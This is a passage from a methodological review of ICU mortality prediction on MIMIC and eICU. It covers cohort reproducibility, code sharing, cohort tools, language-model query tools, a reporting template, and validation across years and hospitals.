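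They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who die, and so depends on the risk threshold for flagging a patient. Adding synthetic records of patients who died tends to raise predicted risks, so part of the gain may come from more patients crossing that threshold. The models also used diagnosis codes and laboratory values from the whole hospital stay, so the result may not carry over to a model that uses only first-day data.

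Hooman and colleagues built fairness into the training of a model on MIMIC-III. Its error rates differed between groups by an average of 4.25 percentage points, compared with 5.80 for a model without demographic inputs and 9.9 to 16.1 for three other methods. Its AUROC was also the highest, at 0.94, against 0.90 for the model without demographic inputs. But the paper gives only the average size of the differences, so readers can't see which groups gained. The same method predicted long ICU stays with an AUROC of 1.00. No model can do that from a patient's first day, so information from later in the stay probably leaked into the inputs, and similar leakage may have affected the mortality results.

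## Reproducing a published cohort and reporting one's own

Anyone with access to MIMIC-IV could in principle repeat a paper's patient selection and check whether the numbers match. Doing so would settle some of the doubts about these fairness results, such as the unexplained exclusions in Noman's study and the surprisingly high number of Black patients in Zhang's. In 2017, three of MIMIC's developers tried to reproduce the patient selections of papers that used earlier versions of the database, and about half the time they got a very different number of patients.

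### The 2017 reproduction study

Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, found 328 studies from January 2015 to March 2017 that used MIMIC, 27 of which reported a mortality model. They added nine studies from reference lists, then dropped six that used waveform data or didn't report an AUROC and two whose rules were too complex to reproduce. The remaining 28 papers contained 38 experiments, because some papers tried several outcomes, observation windows or inclusion rules.

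The team rebuilt each cohort in MIMIC-III from the text of the paper, without contacting its authors. Every rebuilt cohort started with the same four exclusions:

- patients under 15 at ICU admission
- invalid stays, with no charted observations, no heart rate or an incomplete record of ICU admission and discharge
- accounts that the hospital opened for organ donors
- stays shorter than 4 hours

The team then applied each paper's own rules, along with any further rule the paper seemed to imply, most often a minimum stay.

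In half of the 38 experiments, the rebuilt cohort was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. Even this overstates how reproducible the cohorts were, because seven of the experiments were almost certain to match in size. Four used a public competition dataset of 4,000 patients, and three used a random sample of 11,648.

| Published cohort | Patients reported | Patients rebuilt | Mortality reported | Mortality rebuilt |
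|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ICU stays, described in a PhD thesis | 10,066 | 10,696 | 17.0% | 6.4% |
| Medical ICU, stays of 17 to 500 hours | 9,683 | 18,396 | 10.7% | 14.7% |
| Adults with more than six clinical notes | 10,202 | 21,969 | not given | 13.5% |
| Adults with notes, death within a year of discharge | 19,308 | 28,172 | 3.3% | 29.8% |

The third row has the largest gap in the study, 11,767 patients. The first row is one of the closest matches, which Johnson and colleagues credit to the thesis's detailed description. But the rebuilt cohort had a much lower death rate, so the two cohorts can't have contained exactly the same patients.

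The paper doesn't explain this difference. One possible cause is the rule that patients had to be "full code", meaning staff would attempt resuscitation. Doctors often change that status when a patient is dying. If the original study used the status on arrival and the rebuild used the status over the whole stay, the rebuild would have excluded many of the patients who died.

The medical ICU cohort may have failed because "medical ICU" can mean either the unit where the patient's bed is or the medical team responsible for the patient, and some patients lie in a unit that doesn't belong to their team. In the last row, the original researchers probably excluded everyone who died in hospital. They may have found this too obvious to mention, since survival after discharge can only be studied in patients who leave the hospital alive.

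Many papers also did not state the minimum stay, the age at which a patient counted as an adult, or whether return visits to the ICU counted. Readers could rarely look these details up, because only three of the 28 papers had public code.

Johnson and colleagues also trained two simple models on each rebuilt cohort, using basic summaries of vital signs and laboratory tests and no tuning. Logistic regression matched or beat the best published AUROC in 64% of cases, and gradient-boosted trees did so in 82%. The simple models usually had different patients from the published ones, so this doesn't prove that the published models were poor. Many of the original papers were also about something else and used mortality prediction only as a quick check of their method.

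The four experiments on the competition dataset allow a fairer comparison, although the reported death rates still differ slightly from those in the rebuilt cohorts where both are available. The simple gradient boosting model reached an AUROC of 0.846, about average compared with the published values of 0.818, 0.842, 0.846 and 0.860.

### Why AUROCs from different cohorts can't be compared

Because the AUROC compares patients who died with survivors, it depends on which survivors are in the cohort. Suppose a share q of the survivors are easy to tell apart from the patients who died, perhaps because they came for a night of observation after planned surgery. If a model ranks a fraction A_easy of the pairs with these survivors correctly, and a fraction A_hard of the other pairs, then

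AUROC = q · A_easy + (1 − q) · A_hard.

Let Model C have fractions of 0.95 and 0.75, and let Model D be better at both, with 0.97 and 0.77:

| Share of easy survivors | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 80% | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Model D scores 0.02 higher than Model C in every row. But if Model D's developers test it on the first cohort and Model C's developers use the last one, they will report 0.81 for Model D and 0.91 for Model C, and the worse model will look much better. Confidence intervals don't account for this difference between cohorts, because they only cover chance variation within each one.

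In the 2017 study, with a 24-hour window and in-hospital death as the outcome, the same gradient boosting method had an AUROC of 0.790 on a cohort of septic patients and 0.907 on a general cohort of patients over 15. Some of that gap may come from the amount of training data, since the septic cohort had only 2,251 patients.

*Yet Another ICU Benchmark* (2023) introduces a framework for testing models on several ICU databases. According to the paper, frequent claims of the best performance so far are hard to verify, partly because researchers don't always publish their data and code.

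A low score is just as hard to interpret. The models in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) predicted mortality less well than those in similar studies. The paper attributes this to differences in preprocessing and cohort definitions, but its authors also chose not to use several common methods for improving performance. Without a shared cohort, nobody can tell how much each factor lowered the score.

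Data cleaning can have a similar effect. In *Beyond the Model*, Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026) applied eleven filters one at a time, mainly to MIMIC-III, and trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) on seven vital signs from the first 24 hours. Some filters only deleted impossible values. The heart rate filter removed 507 of 1,158,296 entries, the highest being 9,999,999 beats per minute, and cut the standard deviation from 9,291.5 to 24.4.

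Other filters removed whole patients, for example anyone with at least 10% of their hourly values missing. That filter shifted average vital signs in different directions for patients who died and for survivors, which suggests that it changed the prediction problem. According to one passage in the paper, filters of this kind badly damaged mortality prediction, but according to another, this filter improved it by making the two groups easier to separate. The study is therefore evidence that cleaning rules change scores, but not of whether they raise or lower them.

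Subedar and colleagues also suggest a statistical test comparing the model's errors with and without a filter. They take a p-value below 0.0001 as a warning that the filter has changed the problem itself. But the same difference gives a smaller p-value in a larger cohort, so with about 46,000 records a trivial change could fall below that threshold. The number of deaths a filter removes is easier to interpret.

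### How often researchers share their code

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 exercise for MIMIC-IV. Most of the newer evidence is about code sharing, which is necessary for an exact reproduction but doesn't guarantee one.

Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026), in *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, examined 3,967 medical papers that developed, updated or tested a prediction model. All cited TRIPOD, a guideline for reporting such models, or TRIPOD+AI, its 2024 update. Only 12.2% shared code, though the share was higher, at 15.8%, among papers from 2025. Because the researchers who wrote these papers knew of a reporting guideline, the share in the wider field is probably lower.

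The team then examined 380 code repositories:

| Feature | Share of repositories |
|---|---|
| Has a README file | 80.5% |
| README explains the purpose and expected output | 52.1% |
| Lists the software packages it needs | 37.6% |
| Gives the versions of those packages | 21.6% |
| Includes tests of the code | 3.9% |

Among the 286 repositories whose code used random numbers, 64.3% fixed the seed, the starting number that makes a random split repeatable. A language model classified the repositories, and its labels agreed well but not perfectly with those of human reviewers, so the percentages are approximate. Another 38 links did not lead to a usable repository, typically because the repository was private, the address was wrong or the link went to a user's profile.

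These papers cover all of medicine. In intensive care, *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care* reviewed 86 studies that combined several types of data and found public code for 34 of them (40%). Only three reported following TRIPOD or TRIPOD+AI.

Some new MIMIC-IV studies still keep their cohort definitions private. Zhan and colleagues keep their analysis code, cohort definitions and patient-split scripts in a private repository that readers can request access to. The MIMIC-IV licence forbids them to publish patient records, but a script that selects patients needn't contain any. *Improving reproducibility of data analysis and code in medical research* recommends sharing code even when the data must stay private, because the code shows how the researchers cleaned the data and handled missing values.

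### What the shared tools decide for their users

Several tools let researchers avoid writing all of this code themselves. They include the ready-made tables in mimiciv_derived and configurable pipelines such as SurvBench, by Mesinovic and Zhu, and the one by Gupta and colleagues, which Noman's team used. With *ACES*, by Xu, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), the researcher writes the cohort rules in a short file and a program finds the matching patients. A benchmark also supplies the prediction tasks.

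| Tool | What it settles by default | What users can easily overlook |
|---|---|---|
| mimiciv_derived | Item codes, units and score formulas | Most "first-day" windows cover 30 hours, and users still choose the patients |
| Pipeline by Gupta and colleagues | Adults only; fills gaps with the last value, then the mean | It treats diagnoses as known at admission |
| SurvBench | Splits by patient; stays of at least 24 hours | It treats the oldest patients differently in each database |
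| ACES | How to write and apply the rules | The meaning of each event depends on an earlier data conversion |
| *Yet Another ICU Benchmark* | Common variables and tasks across databases | Its standard cohort rules affect every score |

The pipeline by Gupta and colleagues records the user's settings so that others can repeat them. But their paper states that MIMIC records diagnoses at the start of each admission, and the pipeline gives them to the model as fixed features. Coders assign these diagnoses after discharge, so a first-day model may receive a diagnosis of a cardiac arrest that happened on day 6. A second team using the same settings would reproduce the leak. The option to remove outliers by percentile also risks excluding the sickest patients.

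SurvBench prevents two other common leaks by keeping all of a person's stays in the same set and by using only the training data to determine how to fill gaps and scale values. It can also supply the 500 most common diagnosis codes as inputs for MIMIC-IV. For data from a Stanford emergency department, SurvBench keeps only diagnoses dated before the patient arrived, but Mesinovic and Zhu describe no such check for MIMIC-IV.

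SurvBench also drops patients over 89 from eICU, because that database gives their age as text instead of a number. It keeps them in MIMIC-IV, where their age is recorded as 91. A researcher who chooses "adults" for both databases therefore gets the oldest patients in only one of them.

An ACES file has two parts. The first links general events, such as admission, discharge and death, to the codes that a particular dataset uses for them. The second defines periods of time around those events. In the paper's example of predicting death in hospital, the file contains these rules:

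1. Start from each hospital admission.
2. Use all data up to 24 hours after admission, and require at least five recorded events.
3. Require 48 hours after admission without a discharge or death.
4. Label the case by whether the next such event is a death or a discharge.

Another hospital can keep the second part and replace only the codes in the first. A reader can also spot questionable choices in a few lines of the file instead of searching hundreds of lines of SQL. For example, if the model gives its estimate at hour 24, the third rule selects patients by what happens on the following day.

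ACES doesn't clean measurements or build features, so two teams with the same file can still train on different values. It also needs someone to convert the database into a list of events first. If that conversion took deaths only from the hospital record, the same file would miss deaths at home.

A benchmark such as *Yet Another ICU Benchmark* is the best choice for comparing algorithms because every team can use the same patients, variables and outcome. But its defaults may not suit a model for a real hospital. For example, if a benchmark requires a stay of at least 30 hours, the ranking of the algorithms is fair, but the scores exclude patients who die at hour 26.

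### Language models that write the queries

Researchers can now ask for MIMIC-IV data in plain English. *M3* (Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues, 2026) connects language models to the database so that the models can inspect its tables and write and run queries. On 100 test questions answerable from the database, Claude Sonnet 4 got 94 right, and gpt-oss-20B, a smaller open model that ran on a laptop, got 93.

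An error rate of 6% is low for one question, but defining a cohort requires many decisions. A model that makes ten independent choices, each with a 94% chance of being right, gets all ten right only 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54).

The mistakes also matter for cohorts because they changed which patients were counted. When the team asked for the number of current patients aged 60 or over, Claude counted everyone without a date of death and answered 44. The intended answer was 1, the number still in hospital. Both models also interpreted "serology/blood" tests too broadly and found about 40 patients instead of 8. All of these queries ran without an error message.

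Five of the ten questions that at least one model got wrong were ambiguous. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer plain mistakes. But even a model that programs perfectly can't know which of two meanings the researcher intended, so it needs to ask.

Al Attrach and colleagues also gave 100 questions that the database couldn't answer to gpt-oss-20B. It correctly declined 69. In 12 cases, it ran a valid query but gave the result a misleading name. For example, when asked for invoice numbers, it returned billing event identifiers. If a researcher requests a variable that MIMIC-IV doesn't contain, a mislabeled column like this could end up in a mortality model.

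The tests used a 100-patient demonstration version of MIMIC-IV, so the accuracy on the full database is unknown. A language model is still useful for drafting a cohort query, as long as the researcher reads the SQL and checks the count after each exclusion. The paper should include the final SQL, because the same request may produce a different query next time.

### A reporting template

A paper can describe its cohort in a short table, followed by a count of patients at each step. The first table records the choices that a second team would otherwise have to guess:

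| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Database | MIMIC-IV version 3.1, with 94,458 rows in the table of ICU stays |
| Shared code | MIMIC code repository, release 3.0.0 |
| Own code | Public repository, marked with the version used for the paper; package versions and random seed included |
| Unit of analysis | Each person's earliest ICU stay |
| Prediction time | 24 hours after ICU admission, using only values entered by then |
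| Outcome | Death in hospital, from hospital_expire_flag |
| Split | 80% training and 20% test, by subject_id |
| Cohort fingerprint | A hash of the sorted list of stay_ids |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. If two teams get the same hash, they have the same stays, and neither has to send the other any records. Comparing hashes would have revealed the problem with the 10,066 patients in the 2017 study, where the cohort sizes were close but the patients differed.

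The second table lists the exclusions in the order in which the code applies them. Apart from the first two counts of stays, the numbers here are invented:

| After this step | Stays | Deaths | Mortality | Race unknown | Aged 75 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ICU stays | 94,458 | 10,900 | 11.5% | 13.0% | 31.0% |
| Earliest stay per person | 65,366 | 7,090 | 10.8% | 14.4% | 30.6% |
| Alive and in the ICU at hour 24 | 51,600 | 5,340 | 10.3% | 14.9% | 32.0% |
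| At least one heart rate and one blood pressure by hour 24 | 51,400 | 5,310 | 10.3% | 14.9% | 32.0% |

Each row describes the cohort left after one exclusion, so comparing it with the row above shows the effect of that exclusion. The hour-24 rule removed 13,766 patients, 12.7% of whom died, and the last rule hardly changed the cohort. A full version of the table would have a column for every group the paper compares later.

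The wording of the last rule follows advice from Johnson and colleagues, who found "at least 1 heart rate observation" far more useful than "excluded patients missing data". The order of the rules also matters. Taking each person's earliest stay and then requiring 24 hours drops someone whose first stay lasted 10 hours, but applying the 24-hour rule first keeps that person's next stay that meets the minimum.

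Finally, the paper reports its main result again under two or three other reasonable cohorts. Simply repeating the whole analysis mixes two effects, because both the model and the test patients change. Testing each model on both cohorts separates them, as in these invented AUROCs for a main model that scores 0.850 on its own cohort:

| Alternative cohort | Main model, tested on the alternative | Retrained model, tested on the alternative | Retrained model, tested on the main cohort |
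|---|---|---|---|
| Stays of at least 30 hours | 0.836 | 0.837 | 0.849 |
| All ICU stays that reach hour 24 | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| Only patients with a recorded race | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.848 |

In the first row, the main model's AUROC drops from 0.850 to 0.836 only because the test patients are harder to rank. Retraining on the longer stays barely changes the result on the main cohort (0.849), so restricting the cohort to longer stays affects the score much more than the model. Each person has to stay in the same training or test set throughout, or models will be tested on people they were trained on. A matching table of calibration intercepts is also worthwhile, since excluding patients of unknown race can make a model underpredict deaths while barely changing its AUROC.

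TRIPOD+AI already covers much of this, including the eligibility rules, data preparation, handling of missing data and flow of participants through the study. The template adds the deaths and each group's share at every step, the cohort fingerprint and the alternative cohorts.

The guideline also has an item on code availability, 18f, which the original TRIPOD checklist lacked. Sounack and colleagues found that 29.7% of 2025 papers citing TRIPOD+AI shared code, compared with 11.8% of those citing the older version. The new item may have encouraged sharing, but researchers who already share code may be more likely to cite the newer guideline. TRIPOD+AI doesn't specify what a repository should contain, and the same team is preparing an extension, TRIPOD-Code, to do so.

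## Testing the model on later years and other hospitals

A team that reproduces a MIMIC-IV cohort exactly will get the same AUROC, but that AUROC applies only to one Boston hospital in the years the database covers. A hospital that adopts the model will use it on future patients, often in another city, and both the model's ranking of patients by risk and its calibration can be worse for them.

### What can change

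Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, distinguish three kinds of change between training and test data:

- **Covariate shift** is a change in P(x), the mix of features. A hospital with a large trauma unit will have younger patients, for example.
- **Prior probability shift** is a change in P(Y), the death rate.
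- **Concept shift** is a change in P(Y | x), the risk for patients with the same features. A better treatment for septic shock would lower the risk that goes with a low blood pressure on day one.

If a model had learned P(Y | x) perfectly, covariate shift would not harm its calibration. Real models only approximate P(Y | x), and their approximation is worst for the kinds of patients who were rare in training.

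Features can also change even when the patients are similar, because hospitals measure and chart differently. Uddin and colleagues compared the first 48 hours of stays in MIMIC-IV and eICU. Staff recorded a coma score in 99% of MIMIC-IV stays but only 65% of eICU stays. For lactate the figures were 68% and 36%, and for troponin 24% and 5%. A missing lactate is therefore weaker evidence of a stable patient in eICU than in MIMIC-IV.

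Vital signs changed little on average within MIMIC-IV. *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) compares patients labelled 2008–2010 with those labelled 2020–2022. Mean heart rate fell from 84.9 to 83.9 beats per minute. This difference is trivial, and its p-value is tiny (5 × 10⁻⁸) because the groups are so large. The spread of respiratory rates changed more, with the standard deviation falling from 5.7 to 4.2. The paper compares vital signs but not deaths, so these changes are evidence of covariate shift rather than concept drift, which is the paper's term for them.

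Coding rules can change too. Fernández-Narro's team trained a separate mortality model on each year of MIMIC-IV from 2008 to 2019 and tested it on the other years. The models did best on years from the same side of the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10, two versions of the diagnosis and procedure codes, as their training year, even though the team had grouped the codes into broad chapters. A first-day model would avoid this problem because it shouldn't use these codes. The team could also only estimate each admission's year to within about a year, which may make the change at the switch look sharper than it was.

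### What each kind of test can show

| Test | Test patients | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Same hospital, same years | Overfitting to the training patients | Any change in care, charting or population |
| Split by period | Same hospital, later years | New treatments, new software, a changing patient mix | Habits that the hospital has kept throughout |
| External validation | Other hospitals | Dependence on one hospital's patients and habits | Changes after the external data end |

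A split by care unit falls between these. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) holds out each of six MIMIC-IV units in turn, and whole hospitals in eICU. Holding out a unit changes the mix of illnesses, but it is a weaker test than holding out a hospital because the units share a hospital and its record systems.

A random split can hide a serious weakness. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained the real years of care for MIMIC-III under a special agreement. The hospital had replaced its bedside record system in 2008, which changed almost every item code. The code for heart rate, for example, went from 211 to 220045. For each test year, the team trained models on all earlier years to predict death in the ICU from first-day data.

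| Random forest | Random split: AUROC | Future years: average AUROC | Largest drop from the first test year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw item codes | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Codes grouped by clinical meaning | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.06 |

With a random split, the training data included records from both systems, so the model could learn both sets of codes. A model in real use would have had no training examples of the new codes. Grouping 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts, such as a single heart rate concept for both systems, prevented most of the loss in performance.

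MIMIC-IV's bedside data all come from the newer system, so splitting them by period can't test a model on a change this large. Stable results across periods suggest that a model's performance holds as patients and treatment change, but they are weak evidence that it would hold after a change of software.

Uddin's team ran both of the harder tests. They trained a graph neural network on patients labelled 2008–2016 who had stayed at least 48 hours, then tested it on later MIMIC-IV patients and on 54,696 eICU patients:

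| Test patients | Mortality | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, 2008–2016 | 13.1% | 0.878 |
| MIMIC-IV, 2017–2019 | 12.7% | 0.900 |
| MIMIC-IV, 2020–2022 | 15.1% | 0.896 |
| eICU, 205 hospitals | 11.9% | 0.809 |

The ranking and calibration both remained reliable over time, even in the pandemic years, but not at other hospitals. After the team corrected the probabilities using MIMIC-IV patients, the calibration slope was between 0.90 and 0.98 in every MIMIC-IV period but 0.72 in eICU, so the predictions there were too extreme.

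Logistic regression also fell further behind the neural network in the external test. Its AUROC was only about 0.01 lower in each MIMIC-IV test, but 0.08 lower in eICU. Missing measurements probably explain part of the network's own drop in performance in eICU, where its AUROC was 0.852 in stays with a coma score and 0.775 in those without one. The two sets of patients differ in other ways, so missing scores may not explain the whole gap.

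An average over many hospitals can hide the hospitals where a model does badly. In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) studied 50,106 eICU stays at 46 hospitals. They trained one logistic regression on half of the hospitals and tested it on each of the others. Cross-validation on the training hospitals gave an AUROC of 0.854. At the held-out hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933, and the ratio of observed to predicted deaths ranged from 0.56 to 1.43.

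Some of that spread is due to chance, since the smallest hospitals had about 500 stays. If 50 of those patients were expected to die, the ratio would usually fall between about 0.72 and 1.28 from chance alone. The most extreme hospitals fall well outside that range, so the model was probably miscalibrated there.

### Measurement patterns that don't transfer

The number and timing of measurements, like which tests are missing, can help a model predict death. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) tested whether this information remains useful in later years and at other hospitals.

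Pike trained models on 7,762 MIMIC-III patients from the newer record system to predict death in hospital from their first 48 hours in the ICU. The simplest model used mainly the latest value of each measurement. A second model added trajectories (summaries of trend, variability and severity). A third added measurement patterns, such as how often staff took a reading and how long ago they took the last one.

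The test patients were 21,682 people in MIMIC-IV and 43,878 in eICU. To avoid testing on the training period, Pike kept only MIMIC-IV stays that began in 2013 or later.

| Test patients | Features | AUROC | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | Latest values | 0.849 | 0.27 | 1.18 |
| MIMIC-IV | With trajectories | 0.870 | 0.54 | 1.28 |
| MIMIC-IV | With trajectories and measurement patterns | 0.876 | 0.47 | 1.25 |
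| eICU | Latest values | 0.790 | −0.08 | 1.02 |
| eICU | With trajectories | 0.819 | 0.07 | 1.15 |
| eICU | With trajectories and measurement patterns | 0.818 | 0.02 | 1.11 |

Trajectories improved the ranking in both databases. Measurement patterns improved it a little more in Boston but not in eICU. Pike's main measure was log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. When every eICU hospital counted equally, adding measurement patterns made the log loss slightly worse, by 0.003 (95% interval 0.000 to 0.006).

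The calibration intercepts rise and fall with the slopes, so the two were probably estimated together. If so, an intercept of 0.54 doesn't mean that the model underpredicted risk for everyone. With a slope of 1.28, a predicted risk of 12% corresponds to a true risk of about 12%, but 50% corresponds to 63% and 2% to about 1.2%. The predictions were roughly right on average, but too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk patients. Measurement patterns made only a small difference to calibration in either database.

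These patterns can also be useful outside Boston. When Pike trained on eICU, the patterns improved predictions in held-out eICU hospitals and in both MIMIC databases, even with the training set cut to 7,762 patients. But adding MIMIC-IV patients to the original training set brought no clear benefit in eICU. This suggests that a model needs training data that reflects the habits of many hospitals, and that more patients from one hospital are a poor substitute. The databases differ in much besides the number of hospitals, so this isn't proof.

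Using measurement patterns also makes a model more sensitive to missing recent data. Pike deleted the last 12 hours of measurements from the eICU records and compared the result with deleting the same number of measurements at random. Deleting the last 12 hours raised log loss by 0.007 more than random deletion did for the model with trajectories, and by 0.032 more for the one that also used measurement patterns. The same problem could occur at a hospital whose data reach the model late.

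When only a quarter of the measurements remained, models trained on complete eICU records did worse with measurement patterns than without them. Retraining on equally sparse records made measurement patterns helpful again, but the retrained model did worse on complete records.

All of Pike's patients stayed at least 48 hours, so these effects may be larger or smaller in a first-day model. Comparing features with and without measurement patterns is still worthwhile, as long as the comparison includes outside hospitals, because the features that failed to transfer would have looked better in a test on MIMIC-IV alone.

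### Adding data from other hospitals

Pooling records from many hospitals may improve a model for a small group of patients, but Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) found in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* that the result depends heavily on which records are added and which patients are counted.

The researchers used 12 large eICU hospitals. For each one, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others, then added 1,000 patients from another hospital and trained again. As a control, they instead added 1,000 more patients from the same hospital. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst added source. Recalibration here means adjusting the model's probabilities using 200 separate patients.

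| Group | Best | Median | Worst | Best, recalibrated | Median, recalibrated | Worst, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
| Other | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 | +8.7 | +0.1 | −13.0 |
| White | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |

The typical gain was small, and a bad source hurt performance about as much as a good one helped. The best and worst columns somewhat exaggerate the real effects, because the highest and lowest of a dozen noisy results partly reflect chance differences between test sets.

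Overall accuracy often hid losses for some racial groups. At one hospital, each added data source raised accuracy overall and for Black and White patients, but lowered it for patients in the "Other" group. At another, accuracy rose overall and for White patients but sometimes fell sharply for Black patients.

Two obvious ways of choosing a source didn't work. Adding more patients from the group in question didn't reliably help that group, and neither did choosing the hospital whose patients were most similar. The best explanation the team found was what they call mean discrepancy, the gap between the share of a group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome:

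|share flagged − share with the outcome| ≤ 1 − accuracy.

If 15% of a group die and the model flags 5%, at least 10% of its predictions for that group must be wrong. Adding a hospital with few deaths tends to make the model flag fewer patients everywhere, which helps groups it was flagging too often but harms those it was flagging too rarely. Even with no discrepancy between the death rate and the flag rate, the model can be inaccurate, because it can flag the right number of patients but the wrong ones.

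Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing the source well and then recalibrating works best and also improves the worst results. Their table shows that improvement only for White patients. For the other two groups, the worst results got worse after recalibration, perhaps because a sample of 200 patients includes too few from small groups.

The team repeated the experiment on mortality in MIMIC-IV, treating elective, emergency and urgent admissions as the three sources. Adding emergency patients to the urgent ones cut accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, but the urgent group included only 17 Black patients, so the drop is equivalent to less than one person. The overall change in the same row is −0.1 points, although accuracy improved for both White patients and "Other", who together make up 94% of the group. Those figures are hard to reconcile, and the eICU results are better evidence.

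A team that wants to pool data should choose the source by testing each candidate on separate validation patients, with enough deaths in each group to measure the effect. If no source improves predictions for the group it is meant to help, it is safer to leave the training data unchanged.

### A bound on the effect of selection

Sometimes a team has no outside records with the features and outcomes needed to test its model. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, offer a way to use limited information about a wider population to estimate how badly a model might do there.

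Let S be 1 for people in the training database, and let U be the variables that determine who gets into it. The team knows some of these, ũ, such as age and insurance, and has their full distribution in the wider population. For the rest, u*, it needs only means and variances. The loss ℓ measures the error of one prediction, for example as log loss. The bound rests on three assumptions:

1. Among people with the same U, those inside and outside the database have the same mix of features and outcomes.
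2. Every kind of person in the wider population has some chance of being in the database.
3. The loss is never negative.

The average loss in the wider population is then no higher than the average, over the database, of

w · φ · ℓ,

where

w = p(ũ) / p(ũ | S = 1)

and

φ = maxᵤ* p(x, y | ũ, u*, S = 1) / p(x, y | ũ, S = 1).

The weight w corrects for the known differences. Suppose half of the database but only a fifth of the wider population is over 75. Older patients then get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and younger ones 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. If the average loss is 0.40 for older patients and 0.20 for younger ones, the overall average is 0.30 in the database and 0.24 after reweighting.

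The factor φ allows for the variables whose full distribution is unknown. For each combination of features and outcome, the method finds the value of u* at which that combination is most common, and calculates as if everyone had that value. The maximum is at least as large as the average, so φ is never below 1. If φ were 1.25 for every patient, the bound in this example would be 1.25 × 0.24 = 0.30.

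A program tries to identify the variables in u* by searching for those needed to make the reweighted database match the wider population's means and variances. It can pick the wrong variables, in which case the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold.

Liu's team tested the method on All of Us, a large US research programme that links volunteers' survey answers to their medical records. They simulated biased selection from 255,612 participants, so they knew the true loss. The bound was at least as high as the true loss, within a small tolerance, in 97% of the tasks. The next best method, which uses w alone, met this standard in 82%. On fully synthetic data, the bound met it in 90% of the tasks, three other reweighting methods in 50%, and the method that uses w alone in 29%.

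This comparison favors the bound because the other methods try to estimate the true loss, and an accurate estimate will often fall slightly below it. A uselessly high bound would always be valid, so the overshoot matters as much as the validity rate. On average the bound was 0.06 too high in log loss, and in 95% of cases it was no more than 0.17 too high. The team had chosen tasks where the loss rose by at least 0.03 in the wider population, so the overshoot could be larger than that rise.

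The team then treated MIMIC-IV as the biased database and All of Us as the wider population, and tested three outcomes: high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and death within the next 8 hours. For the first two, both datasets had the features and the outcome, and the bound came close to the true increase in loss.

For death within 8 hours, the bound also indicated that the model would do worse outside the hospital. Liu and colleagues could not check this because the All of Us data lacked the outcome and two of the features, platelet count and bicarbonate. They had only indirect support, such as earlier studies in which mortality models from one hospital transferred poorly.

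A more serious problem with the mortality example is that an ICU model is meant for ICU patients at other hospitals, while All of Us represents the general public. Severe illness makes people more likely both to be admitted to hospital and to die, so the first assumption fails unless U captures how ill they are. A more useful experiment would use eICU as the wider population, because it records deaths and the bound could be compared with the true value.

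### A testing procedure

A team with MIMIC-IV and eICU can test its model in four steps:

1. Train on the earlier periods and test on the later ones, using the period labels with the adjustments that returning patients need.
2. Test the unchanged model on eICU, and report results for each hospital with enough deaths as well as the average. The features have to match first. Uddin's team, for example, kept one vital-sign reading per hour, because eICU stores them every five minutes, and converted C-reactive protein results that some hospitals reported in different units.
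3. Recalibrate the model on some of the new patients and test it on the others.
4. Repeat the comparison of patient groups after each of these steps.

eICU covers 2014 and 2015 in the United States, so even a good result there leaves later years and other countries untested.

The simplest recalibration adds a constant a to every logit:

logit p_new = logit p + a.

Suppose a model predicts 115 deaths among 1,000 patients at a new hospital, and 70 die. Setting the intercept a to −0.6 multiplies each patient's predicted odds of death by 0.55. The last column shows the result of also fitting a slope, which is about 0.75.

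| Patients | Deaths | Original risk | New intercept | New intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 24 (4%) | 5% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 300 | 24 (8%) | 15% | 8.8% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 22 (22%) | 40% | 26.8% | 20.8% |
| **Predicted deaths** | 70 | 115 | 70 | 70 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The new intercept corrects the total, but the model still predicts too little risk for the first group and too much for the last. Adjusting the slope fixes most of that error. Neither change affects the AUROC, because the three groups stay in the same order. If the ranking is too poor for the intended use, the team needs better features or a new model.

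The threshold also needs to be reconsidered after recalibration. At a threshold of 30%, the original model flags the 100 patients at highest risk, and the recalibrated versions flag nobody.

Recalibration needs far less local data than training a new model. In the 2018 eICU study, Johnson and colleagues compared the two approaches at one hospital. A model trained at other hospitals kept its AUROC of 0.849 however many local patients they used to recalibrate it. A model trained only on local patients started at 0.614 and reached 0.796 after 2,400 patients.

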